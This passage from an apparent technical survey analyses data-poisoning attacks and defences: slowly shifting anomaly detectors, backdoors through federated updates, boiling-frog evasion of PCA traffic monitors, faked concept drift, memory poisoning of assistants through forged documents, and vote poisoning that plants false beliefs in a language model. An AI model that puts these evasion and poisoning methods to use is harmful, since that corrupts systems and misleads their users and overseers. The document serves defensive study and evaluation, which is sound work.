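Many systems instead keep the latest n points and drop the oldest. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent because the movement is still roughly linear, but it is easier to attack. Each new point replaces one that lies behind the moving centre, so the centre moves by more than r/n. The same attack needs about 16,700 points to move the centre 3 radii. In the long run, the centre moves about 2 radii, instead of 1, for every n poisoned points.

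The table compares the three designs for n = 10,000. Its last column shows how many honest points the detector needs to complete 90% of a genuine change, if the change is small enough that the detector accepts the new points.

| What the detector uses | Poison to move 1 radius | Poison to move 3 radii | Honest points to follow a genuine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every past point | 17,200 | 190,900 | 90,000 |
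| A mean with fixed weight 1/n | 10,000 | 30,000 | 23,000 |
| The latest n points | 6,900 | 16,700 | 9,000 |

The designs come in the same order in every column, so the ones that adapt faster are also easier to mislead.

Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point nearest to each new one. This should preserve variety in the stored data and reduce the attacker's gain from each replacement. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 poisoned ones, the centre still moved linearly, and it moved faster in higher dimensions. A rough estimate of the gain from one replacement is n^(−1/d) times the radius, for n stored points in d dimensions. With 100 points, that is 0.1 radii in two dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred, where stored points are far apart and the nearest one can be far behind the new one.

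They then attacked this version using real web traffic. The detector learned from 250 ordinary requests, and the attacker wanted it to accept one of 20 known exploits. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the training points, because the exploits lay close to the edge of the accepted region and the region only had to move a short distance.

### When honest data pulls the centre back

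So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Suppose instead that only a share ν of new points is poisoned and that the honest points have their mean at the original centre. Once a fixed-weight detector has moved by D radii, a poisoned point pushes it a further 1/n radii on average, while an honest point pulls it back by D/n. These forces balance when

ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement rises towards this value without exceeding it. At ν = 0.05, it stays below 0.053 radii no matter how long the attack lasts. With n = 10,000, it reaches half that limit after about 7,300 new points of both kinds. The limit is much looser for larger shares. It is 0.25 radii at 20%, 1 radius at 50% and 3 radii at 75%, and there is no limit at 100%.

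The result assumes that the average position of honest points doesn't change and that all of them lie within r of the original centre. It also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after its centre has moved. This last assumption is unrealistic, because a shifted detector would reject some honest points on the far side, and those points would no longer help pull the centre back.

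Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule based on false alarms. If the detector's false-positive rate on honest data exceeds α, it reloads a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The limit becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly higher than before.

They also simulated 500,000 arrivals at ν = 0.05, but real traffic is a more useful test because the formula is exact within its own model. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, and the formula predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For the exploit with a predicted share of 15.2%, the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

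The agreement is impressive, but the safety margin is small. At a 5% share, the centre can move 0.053 radii, and the nearest exploit needed 0.058. The false-alarm rule is also harder to apply than it looks from the formula. The experiments estimated the false-positive rate on 500 held-out requests, so a rate of 0.5% means only two or three alarms. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably. An attacker who only wants to stop the detector from learning could also trigger the rule on purpose.

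Whether 5% is a lot depends on the system. On a busy website, 5% could mean millions of requests. For the purchasing assistant, one person could easily write most of the messages about a small supplier. In a chat session that trains its own adapter, the user supplies all the data, so if that user is malicious, there is no clean data to counteract the poisoned data.

### Clipping model updates

Norm clipping applies a step limit to a contributor's update. The server chooses a maximum length C and shortens any update that exceeds it:

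g′ = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

With a length limit of C = 5, an update of (30, 40), which has length 50, shrinks to (3, 4) and keeps its direction. If the server then averages m updates, f of them malicious, the malicious ones can move the average by at most fC/m per round.

With one dishonest company out of ten and C = 5, that is 0.5 units a round, or 50 over 100 rounds, which is ten times the length the server allows for any single update. If the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, honest updates will usually counteract the change, as honest points do in the centroid detector. But a backdoor can depend on a trigger that honest data never contains, so honest updates may do little to reverse it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, so honest data may have some effect, but not enough for a defender to rely on.

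To limit the total, the server can also check the distance from the reference model after each round and pull the model back if it has gone too far:

w′ = w₀ + (w − w₀) × min(1, R / ‖w − w₀‖)

With R = 10, the attacker above would reach the limit after 20 rounds and get no further.

A gentler method is to move the model a small share ρ of the way back to the reference in every round. If one round of training can move the model by at most δ, its distance from the reference can never exceed δ/ρ, because at that distance the move back is ρ × δ/ρ = δ, which cancels the largest possible step. With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the total limit is again 10.

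Either total limit still permits any backdoor that fits within 10 units. Baruch and colleagues found in their experiments that shifting each parameter by a fifth of a standard deviation was enough to plant a backdoor, so a limit that allows useful learning may well also allow a backdoor.

### The boiling frog

The standard example of slow poisoning, in which training data changes too gradually to be noticed, comes from internet traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector of sudden surges in network traffic, such as the flood sent to a victim in a denial-of-service attack.

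The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. It measures the traffic on every link of the network and treats the four main directions of variation as normal. For each new measurement, it subtracts the part that lies along those directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. Because traffic patterns change, each week the operator removes anything the detector flagged from the previous week's data and retrains the detector on the rest.

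An attacker who plans to flood a route can prepare by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along it. The chaff makes the route's volume more variable, which tilts the directions used to model normal traffic towards that route. When the flood arrives, more of it looks normal and the remainder is smaller.

The experiments used data from Abilene, a backbone network in the United States with 12 nodes. The detector took 54 link measurements every five minutes, or 2,016 sets a week. Before poisoning, it missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased traffic along the route by an average of 10% for one week, the detector missed 24%.

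The boiling-frog version spreads the chaff over several weeks. When traffic rose by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting past the detector after three weeks. If the increases compound, the total rise is about 16%. Each week's traffic looks normal because the detector compares it with a model trained on the previous week's traffic, which was already slightly poisoned. A rule that rejected weekly increases above 5% would let the whole attack through.

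A tighter rule would mainly slow the attack. In his 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson tested attacks in which the amount of poison grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, proposed a defence that changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

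MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the variance is 2 and the MAD is 1. If the last value becomes 100, the variance rises to 1,522 but the MAD is still 1. Occasional bursts of chaff therefore have much less influence on which directions the detector treats as normal. ANTIDOTE also replaces the alarm threshold, which was based on a normal distribution of the remainders, with one based on a Laplace distribution, in which large values are more likely. Nelson found that keeping the old threshold with the new directions would have flagged too much normal traffic.

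On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as ordinary PCA. With 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms got only slightly worse, while ordinary PCA's got much worse. Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate amounts of chaff brought ordinary PCA close to random guessing.

Like the median in federated learning, the MAD relies on an honest majority, so an attacker who can add suitable traffic to more than half of the five-minute intervals could still shift it. ANTIDOTE also retrains every week without a fixed reference. It reduces the influence of each week's poison but doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the model can move in total.

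### Bounding the damage from an attacker who adapts

The boiling-frog attacker follows a preset schedule. An attacker who can observe the model might do better by choosing each poisoned example based on the model's current state. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove limits on the damage any such attacker can do.

One analysis assumes that each new data point z comes from the attacker with probability ε. The attacker sees the whole learning process and can choose any point from a permitted set. After each point, a fixed rule updates the model's parameters from θ to θ′. The aim is to bound the long-run average of some harm ℓ(θ).

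The proof assigns a number λ(θ) to every possible state of the model. For each state and each permitted poisoned point, the defender computes

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where E is the average over the honest data and the chance of poisoning. The largest possible value of this expression, B, is the certificate. In a long run of steps, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average harm cannot exceed B. Any function λ gives a valid bound (provided that λ cannot fall without limit), but a badly chosen one gives a bound too high to be useful.

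Bose and colleagues illustrate this with a system that estimates the mean of its data. In a simple version with one number, suppose the true mean is 0 and honest data has a variance of 1. The attacker supplies 5% of the points and can choose any value from −5 to 5. The system updates its estimate by

θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z

and the harm is the squared error θ². The defender can choose λ(θ) = 7θ². The worst poisoned point is then whichever of −5 and 5 pushes the estimate further from 0, and the expression becomes

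−0.33θ² + 0.315|θ| + 0.154

Its largest value is 0.229, when the estimate is about 0.48 from the truth. An attacker therefore cannot push the average squared error above 0.229, even by watching every update. Without an attack, the error would be 0.053. An attacker who sent 5 every time would raise it to 0.175, so adapting to the updates can add at most another 0.054 in this example.

Slower learning would reduce the error but not eliminate it. If 5% of the data comes from an attacker who always sends 5, the average estimate settles at 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 whatever the step size. Smaller steps only reduce the random variation around 0.25.

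The researchers used their certificate to tune a defence that adds random noise to each update. They trained it on 10 normal distributions in 20 dimensions, tested it on 50 others, and report much lower error than without a defence. This result is hard to reconcile with their formula, where the noise appears only in a term that raises the bound. In the example above, adding noise with a variance of 1 to each data point would raise the bound from 0.229 to about 0.30. The noise is also unlikely to confuse an attacker who sees the current estimate. However, the proof doesn't depend on this defence and remains useful without it.

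They also derived certificates for linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. The learning rule shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, by an amount that σ controls. If every data vector has length at most 1, the length of the weight vector can never exceed 1/σ. With σ = 0.01, the limit is 100. The limit comes from the same balance between a maximum step and a steady pull that produced δ/ρ above, with 0 as the reference point.

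The team tested these classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Three kinds of attack always caused less loss than the certified bound. Any attack must stay within the bound if the proof is correct, so this result shows little about how much damage a better attack could do. The gap might be due to a loose bound or weak attacks.

ServiceNow, whose researchers took part in the work, suggests in its summary *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* that the method can protect reward models, which score a language model's answers during training from human feedback. False ratings could therefore alter the language model's behaviour. The supporting experiment used a linear model on text features from BERT, an older language model whose parameters stayed fixed. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks that learn from human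 feedback to future work.

The certificate also requires the defender to define harm in advance and to know how honest data is distributed. In practice, the team tuned its systems on similar datasets and hoped the results would carry over. The bound covers average harm over a long period, so a system that normally behaves well could still behave disastrously for a short time. Certificates based on training separate models on separate parts of the data avoid some of these restrictions, but they hold only if the attacker can reach a limited number of parts.

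### Choosing a limit

A defender who can't prove a bound on damage has to choose which distance to measure. Measuring the distance between the old and new parameters takes little computation, but if each parameter is limited separately, a big model can still move a long way overall. Some parameters also affect behaviour much more than others, so a small movement can change an important answer while a large one changes almost nothing.

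The company could instead measure behaviour by giving the reference model and the new model the same 500 purchasing requests and counting how many answers differ. This is easier to interpret, and the company can weight a changed payment more heavily than a changed greeting. But it covers only those 500 requests, so it would miss a backdoor that needs a secret phrase, and an attacker who knew the requests could avoid changing those answers. It therefore makes sense to use both measures and keep some of the requests secret.

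The reference point for a limit can matter more than the limit's size. In the centroid detector, the accepted region moves with the learned centre, so an attacker with 75% of the traffic can move the centre 3 radii. If the region stayed fixed around the original centre, the same attacker could move the learned centre by at most 0.75 radii, and even one who controlled all the data could move it by at most 1 radius. However, a fixed region eventually rejects honest data if normal behaviour changes permanently.

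The company therefore has to renew its reference from time to time. If it renews the reference after every retraining, the total limit becomes another step limit, and the boiling-frog attack works again. If it renews the reference once a year with R = 6, an attacker can move the model up to 6 units a year. A new reference should pass checks that don't rely on its distance from the old one, and the company should keep older references to measure movement over several years.

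An attacker who sends 10,000 messages in an hour can also fill a window that holds a fixed 10,000 examples and normally covers a month. The company could instead define the window by time and cap the share of examples from any one source. The ν/(1 − ν) result supports the cap because the final displacement depends on the attacker's share, not on the size of the window. A larger window still slows the attack, which gives other checks more time to detect it.

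Tight limits can also slow or block legitimate learning. Suppose clean retraining normally moves the purchasing assistant by about 1 unit a month and the company sets the step limit at 1.5. If the business then opens a factory in another country, the assistant might need to move by 4 units to learn the new suppliers and tax rules. This would take three months, and a total limit of 3 would prevent it entirely. Raising the step limit to 4 would remove the delay but also allow an attacker to move the model up to 4 units every month.

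A steady pull towards the reference can also stop the model from fully learning an honest change. If honest training closes 10% of the remaining gap in each round and the pull takes the model 5% of the way back, the model settles at only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 67% of the change, however much honest data arrives. The company could keep the normal limits and let someone approve a larger change when there is a documented reason for it, such as the new factory. That person would then have to judge whether the new data really reflects the factory or only looks as if it does.

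## Telling an attack from a genuine change

Whoever approves the larger change for the new factory needs to know whether the business has really changed or someone has made it look that way. Statistical tests called drift detectors can help by comparing recent results with earlier ones and raising an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. Finding the cause is much harder, and the usual detectors don't do it.

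### What a drift alarm measures

Suppose the purchasing assistant sorts invoices by department and staff correct its mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over the t invoices since its last reset, along with the standard deviation

σ = √( p(1 − p) / t )

It stores the values p_min and σ_min from the point where p + σ was lowest. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give two alarm levels for RDDM, a later version of the method that also discards outdated results:

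warning: p + σ ≥ p_min + 2σ_min

drift: p + σ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min

If the assistant gets 5% of its first 1,000 invoices wrong, σ is 0.69 percentage points. The warning level is then 6.4% and the drift level 7.1%. If the error rate on later invoices jumps to 20%, a detector with these levels gives a warning after about 50 new invoices and declares drift after about 100.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift if the two error rates satisfy

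|μ_old − μ_new| > ε, where ε = √( ln(4n/α) / 2m )

Here n is the length of the window, α controls how often the test gives false alarms, and m = 1/(1/n_old + 1/n_new). (Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the harmonic mean is twice this value. The original method uses the smaller number.) With α = 0.002, the error rates have to differ by 12.3 points if each part has 1,000 invoices, and by 4.2 points if each has 10,000. ADWIN lets the window grow while it detects no change, so it can eventually detect a slow rise that a week-by-week comparison would miss.

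Neither test is much use against a narrow attack. If one supplier sends one in every 500 invoices and the assistant starts paying that supplier's invoices to the wrong account, the overall error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. ADWIN would need a window of about 12 million invoices to detect that rise, and someone would also have to mark the payments as errors.

Both tests use only a record of whether each answer was right or wrong. A new tax rule, a careless new employee, a broken scanner and an attacker can all produce the same record. The detector also depends on corrections that an attacker may be able to submit. If the assistant files an invoice properly and the attacker "corrects" it, DDM counts an error.

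The usual response to an alarm makes this worse. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how a system starts storing new examples at the warning level, trains a replacement model on them and switches to it when the detector declares drift. An attacker who triggers the alarm with false corrections can therefore get a working model replaced by one trained partly on those corrections.

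### Faking, delaying and exaggerating a change

Korycki and Krawczyk call this adversarial concept drift, and it can take several forms. Suppose the assistant learns from past decisions which orders need a manager's approval, and the limit is €5,000. An attacker could submit examples of unapproved €9,000 orders to teach the assistant a change that never happened. If the company really does raise the limit to €10,000, the attacker could submit examples that follow the old rule, which would delay the assistant's adjustment. Or the attacker could exaggerate the change by submitting examples of unapproved €30,000 orders. This last form is probably the hardest to notice, because staff expect a change and the detector correctly flags one.

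The attacker can also waste the defender's time. Many systems have a person label only the examples that look most informative, and poisoned examples that resemble a new pattern will be among those selected. Labelling them uses up the labelling budget, even if every label is correct.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish scattered false examples from groups of examples that form a coherent false pattern. Outlier filters may catch some of the scattered ones, but a coherent group looks like a new kind of normal data. Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each example and its label. It averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 examples, follows the trend, and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one. Two additions are meant to resist poison. One limits the influence of extreme examples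 on training, and the other models noise in the inputs and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

They compared it with five existing detectors on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. In one test they gave 5% to 25% of the examples random wrong labels. In the other they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. The new detector came first on every stream in both tests, and also when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. With the artificial patterns, the models that relied on the older detectors did worse than random guessing. The poisoned examples alone can hardly explain this, because 100 patterns make up at most 2.5% of a stream. False alarms may have caused much of the poor performance by making the system discard good models.

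The ranking of the detectors is more trustworthy than the size of the new detector's advantage, because the score's definition does not match how it is used. Korycki and Krawczyk define "Relative Loss of Robustness" as the share of performance lost to poisoning, but they treat higher values as better. Averaged over the streams, the new detector scored 0.82 and the next best 0.66 with wrong labels, and 0.75 and 0.46 with artificial patterns. These are presumably shares of performance kept, since the paper reports no sharp decline for the new detector. The printed formula also divides by the number of poisoning levels twice, so with five levels it could never give a value above 0.2.

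These attackers also didn't adapt to the detector. They flipped labels at random or used a standard generator, while a real attacker could choose examples that are easy to reconstruct. A genuine change also starts as a small amount of unusual data, so a detector that discounts such data should be slower to recognise the change. If it isn't slower, it will accept a fake change that an attacker introduces gradually.

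### Monitoring scores when there are no labels

Some systems get no corrections at all, or get them too late. A safety classifier, which scores how likely a message is to be harmful, usually runs without anyone checking its answers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores themselves with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

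D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

F(s) is the share of messages that score at most s. If 90% of the reference messages score at most 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless messages, recorded the highest D in each and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The tests covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests, mixed languages and text optimised to fool a classifier. Each stream had 500 harmless messages followed by 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 messages, detection took 39.7 messages on average.

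False-alarm rates varied between 2.0% and 9.5% depending on the classifier, so Leong also tried a betting test. For each message, the test computes p, which is small when harmless reference messages rarely score that far from the middle of their range, and multiplies a running total by 0.3 × p^(−0.7). An ordinary message with p = 0.5 roughly halves the total, while one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. The alarm goes off at 1,000, so a total that starts at 1 reaches it after four such messages in a row. The test keeps 50 totals with different starting points so that a long quiet period doesn't hide a sudden change. It gave false alarms on at most 1% of the harmless streams. It caught every change for the two smaller classifiers but only 57% to 77% of changes for the two built on large language models.

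These results are of limited use for detecting poisoning. After the change, nearly every message in a stream was harmful, and Leong states that the benchmark measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move D by about 0.05, but two samples of 100 harmless messages will differ by about 0.19 or more in one comparison out of 20. Ordinary variety also causes false alarms, which rose 5.4-fold on more mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

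An alarm reveals little about its cause, as an accident in the experiment shows. One of the tested changes hid harmful passages inside long texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which completely removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still raised alarms, after 24 to 47 messages on average, largely in response to the surrounding harmless text. The false-alarm figures also need some caution, because the harmless test streams overlapped with the data used to set the thresholds.

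### A limit on what timing and source can reveal

Among the other clues in an agent's memory, two are common and easy to check. One is recency, the time since something last confirmed the belief that a new statement contradicts. The other is the channel through which the statement arrived, such as a user's message or a shared file.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two clues:

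(share of forged claims accepted) + (share of genuine changes rejected) ≥ 1 − δ

δ is the smallest total variation distance that attackers can achieve between forged claims and genuine changes, based on their timing and source. For any set of timing and source combinations, the share of genuine changes that fall in it may differ from the share of forged claims that do, and the total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets. Attackers can reduce it by copying the timing and source of genuine changes.

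To prove this, suppose a rule accepts everything in a set A, which contains a fraction G of all genuine changes and a fraction F of all forged claims. Its two error rates add up to F + (1 − G) = 1 − (G − F), and G − F can't exceed the distance.

If δ = 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 70% against the best forger, so a system that accepts only 20% of forged claims must reject at least half of the genuine changes. For example, employees might report half of their real changes in their own messages and the rest in shared files, while an attacker gets 20% of forged claims into employees' messages by tricking people into pasting them. A system that accepts only claims made in messages would have exactly these error rates. Accepting claims from both sources would avoid rejecting genuine changes, but it would also accept every forged claim.

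The same argument applies to any set of clues. DDM uses only errors, so if an attacker can produce the same pattern of errors as a real change, δ is 0 and no rule based on that pattern can do better than random guessing.

Hossain and colleagues tested a filter that accepts claims from the user's channel and rejects the rest. On 480 matched pairs of claims, it accepted 20.8% of the forged ones and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones. The estimated distance was 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66.5%, and before rounding they added up to that minimum. Reaching this minimum implies that knowing the timing, which the researchers sorted into eight ranges, could not have improved the filter on this sample. However, they tested only one possible attack, and a better forger could make the distance smaller.

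A system can avoid the limit by using more information. A separate classifier that read the whole history of each interaction had error rates that added up to only 33% against the same attack. The system can also ask the user, whose answer is evidence the attacker may not control.

### How CAPTURE decides

CAPTURE does both. It is a memory system for assistants that learn their users' preferences. A language model with 3 billion parameters extracts each claim along with its scope, source and likely duration. A second component, the gate, keeps a numerical summary of the user's history that also changes with the time between messages. For each claim it gives a probability to six actions. Suppose the purchasing assistant has stored that an employee likes detailed reports on suppliers:

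| Action | When it would fit |
|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | The employee jokes, "Great, another forty pages" |
| Add a new belief | She asks for prices in euros |
| Narrow the old belief | She wants short reports, but only for the Monday meeting |
| Revise it | She has changed jobs and now needs only summaries |
| Quarantine the claim | A shared document claims that she no longer wants risk warnings |
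| Ask her | The gate can't choose between the other actions |

The system asks when the entropy of the six probabilities, −Σ p ln p, exceeds 1.24, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice between three or four actions. The researchers set this threshold so that the system would ask at most once in 12 interactions.

CAPTURE stores beliefs in three layers. Without fresh confirmation, a belief's confidence falls in proportion to exp(−γt), where t is in days and γ depends on the layer:

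| Layer | γ per day | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, such as someone's profession | 0.01 | 87% |
| Contextual, such as a preference for one project | 0.1 | 25% |
| Transient, such as today's goal | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Overwriting a stable belief takes two confident statements from the user in different sessions, or three in the same session. The same-session option looks weak, because three passages pasted from one forged document might be enough.

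A quarantined claim decays at 0.135 per day and reaches 15% after 14 days. The system then removes it unless matching evidence has arrived. Of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended this way.

### Results, and an attacker who has the weights

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,400 simulated histories, each with 12 to 20 events, and kept 480 from 96 simulated users for testing. An attack counted as successful if the false preference reached usable memory and then changed an answer. For the last column, the attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's trained weights, produced 32 paraphrases of each false claim and used the one the copy was most likely to accept.

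| Method | Poisoning success | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored | Poisoning success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent statements take priority | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | not tested |
| Source-only filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 24.7% |

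Against ordinary attacks, CAPTURE beat the source-only filter on both security and adaptation. Most of the security gain came from attacks in which the user pasted text that the attacker had planted in a document. The filter treats the user's channel as trusted, so it let through 43.6% of these attacks, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. When the false claim came directly from an outside document, the filter did slightly better (4.8% against 7.0%). CAPTURE also uses the source, and removing that information raised poisoning success by 14 points.

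The simpler model in the third row of the table, a standard Transformer with no layers of belief, achieved much of the improvement. Labelled training data therefore accounts for much of CAPTURE's advantage over the filter.

The adaptive attacker more than doubled CAPTURE's poisoning rate but barely affected the filter, which doesn't use the wording. The filter then did better by 2.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Against this attacker, CAPTURE's only advantage is therefore that it follows more genuine changes. The attack was modest, a search over 32 paraphrases. Attackers can also succeed by repeating a small change over many turns, which is close to how real preferences drift. About 21% of the successful attacks in the ordinary test did this.

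All these figures come from conversations written by language models, and the program that designed the conversations also supplied the training labels. The researchers used a different language model and different simulated users for the test set, which makes memorisation less likely. But people checked only 300 of the histories, and independent annotators agreed with the program's choice of action 83.6% of the time. Twelve outsiders who had seen none of the benchmark's attacks also wrote 240 new ones, which succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter. CAPTURE still did better than the filter, but the success rates differed from those on the benchmark.

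### Forty people and a clarifying question

The researchers also collected real histories from forty participants, who used an assistant without long-term memory for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, the participants labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or wrong. The researchers then replayed the frozen histories to each memory system and inserted six attacks per person, 240 in total, which the participants never saw.

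Poisoning succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the source-only filter, a difference of about seven attacks. The 95% intervals, 7% to 18% and 9% to 22%, overlap heavily, so the study doesn't establish that CAPTURE is safer on real histories. The evidence that it personalises well is stronger. A language-model judge preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without memory 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the filter's answers.

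The study doesn't test how people respond to the clarifying question either. During the replay, CAPTURE used the participant's stored label as the answer, which was always right by design. In the simulated benchmark, answers were right 92% of the time. The questions matter a lot to the system, since poisoning success in the benchmark rose by 5 points without them. The theory behind them assumes that an attacker can't influence the answer.

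That assumption is reasonable for preferences, because an employee knows whether she wants shorter reports. But she may know nothing about a supplier's bank account beyond what she read in the forged email.

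## Requiring evidence from independent sessions

When one employee can't confirm a fact alone, such as a supplier's new bank account, the assistant could wait until other people confirm it in other sessions. CAPTURE similarly quarantines doubtful claims about one user's preferences, and a company can extend the idea to facts that many users share.

An attacker may spread an attack over weeks, so that each session contains something slightly odd but none looks alarming. Operators may also recognise this kind of attack by combining the weak signs across sessions. This works best against an attacker who controls many sessions, while a quorum, meaning a minimum number of supporting sessions, stops one who controls only a few.

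### A rule for accepting a change

The company could set four minimums for any change to a supplier's bank details:

sessions ≥ 2, people ≥ 2, kinds of source ≥ 2, total weight ≥ 3

Evidence that is harder to forge gets more weight. For example, an email or an invoice might count for 0.5, and a call to the phone number already on file might count for 2.5.

| Evidence for the new account | Sessions | People | Kinds of source | Weight | Decision |
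|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three employees paste the same email | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Wait |
| The same, counting copies once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Wait |
| Two employees receive an email and an invoice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | Wait |
| One employee has the email, another makes the call | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | Accept |

The evidence must meet both the weight and count requirements, because a forged email and a forged invoice would be enough to meet the counts, and a few heavily weighted items from one careless employee could meet the weight requirement.

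These numbers are only an illustration, but a related security problem has a published rule of the same form. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, look for employees who misuse their access. Their system confirms an alert about someone only if

S > θ, kinds of evidence ≥ 2, and total evidence weight ≥ 2.5

where S is the person's risk score and θ is a threshold, which starts at 4.24 for ordinary staff. If a large download has weight 1.5 and a suspicious email 0.8, the total is 2.3, so the system doesn't confirm the alert even if the risk score is 6.

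In simulations with eight malicious insiders, a version without this gate confirmed 49.3 false alerts per run, while the gated version confirmed 0.2. The share of insiders detected fell from 100% to 84%, and the average time to detection rose from 16 steps to 53. In the gated version, Kausar and colleagues also compared people with others in similar roles and ignored routine events, so the drop in false alerts can't be attributed to the gate alone. The simulation also supplied clues about each person's intentions, which a real company would have to infer from logs.

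Their gate delays action against a suspect, so stricter minimums let more attackers through. In the purchasing assistant, stricter minimums delay the change itself, which blocks more attackers but also delays more genuine changes.

### How many sessions are enough?

Suppose 20 sessions a week mention a supplier. Each has a 5% chance of being hostile, independently of the others, and every hostile session supports the same false claim. The chance that at least q of n sessions are hostile is

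P(X ≥ q) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = q to n

where p is 0.05 and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j sessions from n. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a true change that each session has a 10% chance of mentioning.

| Sessions required | False claim passes in a week | False claim passes at least once in a year | True change passes in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
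| 1 | 64% | nearly 100% | 88% |
| 2 | 26% | nearly 100% | 61% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 98% | 32% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 57% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 13% | 4.3% |

A quorum of three looks fairly safe for one week but will almost certainly fail within a year if the attack continues. With a quorum of five, the false claim has about a one-in-eight chance of passing during the year, but the true change takes an average of 23 weeks to pass.

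These figures hold only if the count restarts each week. If old support never expires, one hostile session a week will eventually meet any fixed quorum.

### When twenty sessions amount to one

The calculation also depends on the sessions being independent. Suppose instead that all 20 rely on the same price list, and there is a 5% chance that someone has forged it. The chance of at least five hostile sessions is then 5%, about 19 times higher than before, and it would stay at 5% even if all 20 sessions had to agree.

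Sessions may also be only partly dependent. If every pair has correlation r, a standard formula for the effective number of independent sessions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 sessions and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives about 4. It describes the reliability of an average, so it is only a rough guide to quorums, but it shows how quickly a common source can reduce the value of extra sessions. The company should therefore trace each claim to its origin, and count a forwarded email, a summary of it and a note based on the summary as one source.

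A Sybil attack also removes independence, because one attacker controls several accounts. An attacker with five false accounts can satisfy a quorum of five every time, whatever share of the other sessions is hostile. The identity requirement is therefore only as strong as the procedure for creating an identity. Accounts that the company issues to its employees are much better evidence than free accounts that anyone can open.

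Sometimes an attacker doesn't need false accounts. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes, where one person's votes can change the model for everyone. The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can ask it to choose at random between a true and a false statement and then upvote the false one.

The researchers simulated this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 200 poisoned votes in a set of 2,000. The poison described an imaginary animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false description over the correct answer 5% of the time in a two-option test. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack without the added question mostly just removed the model's preference for the correct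 answer.

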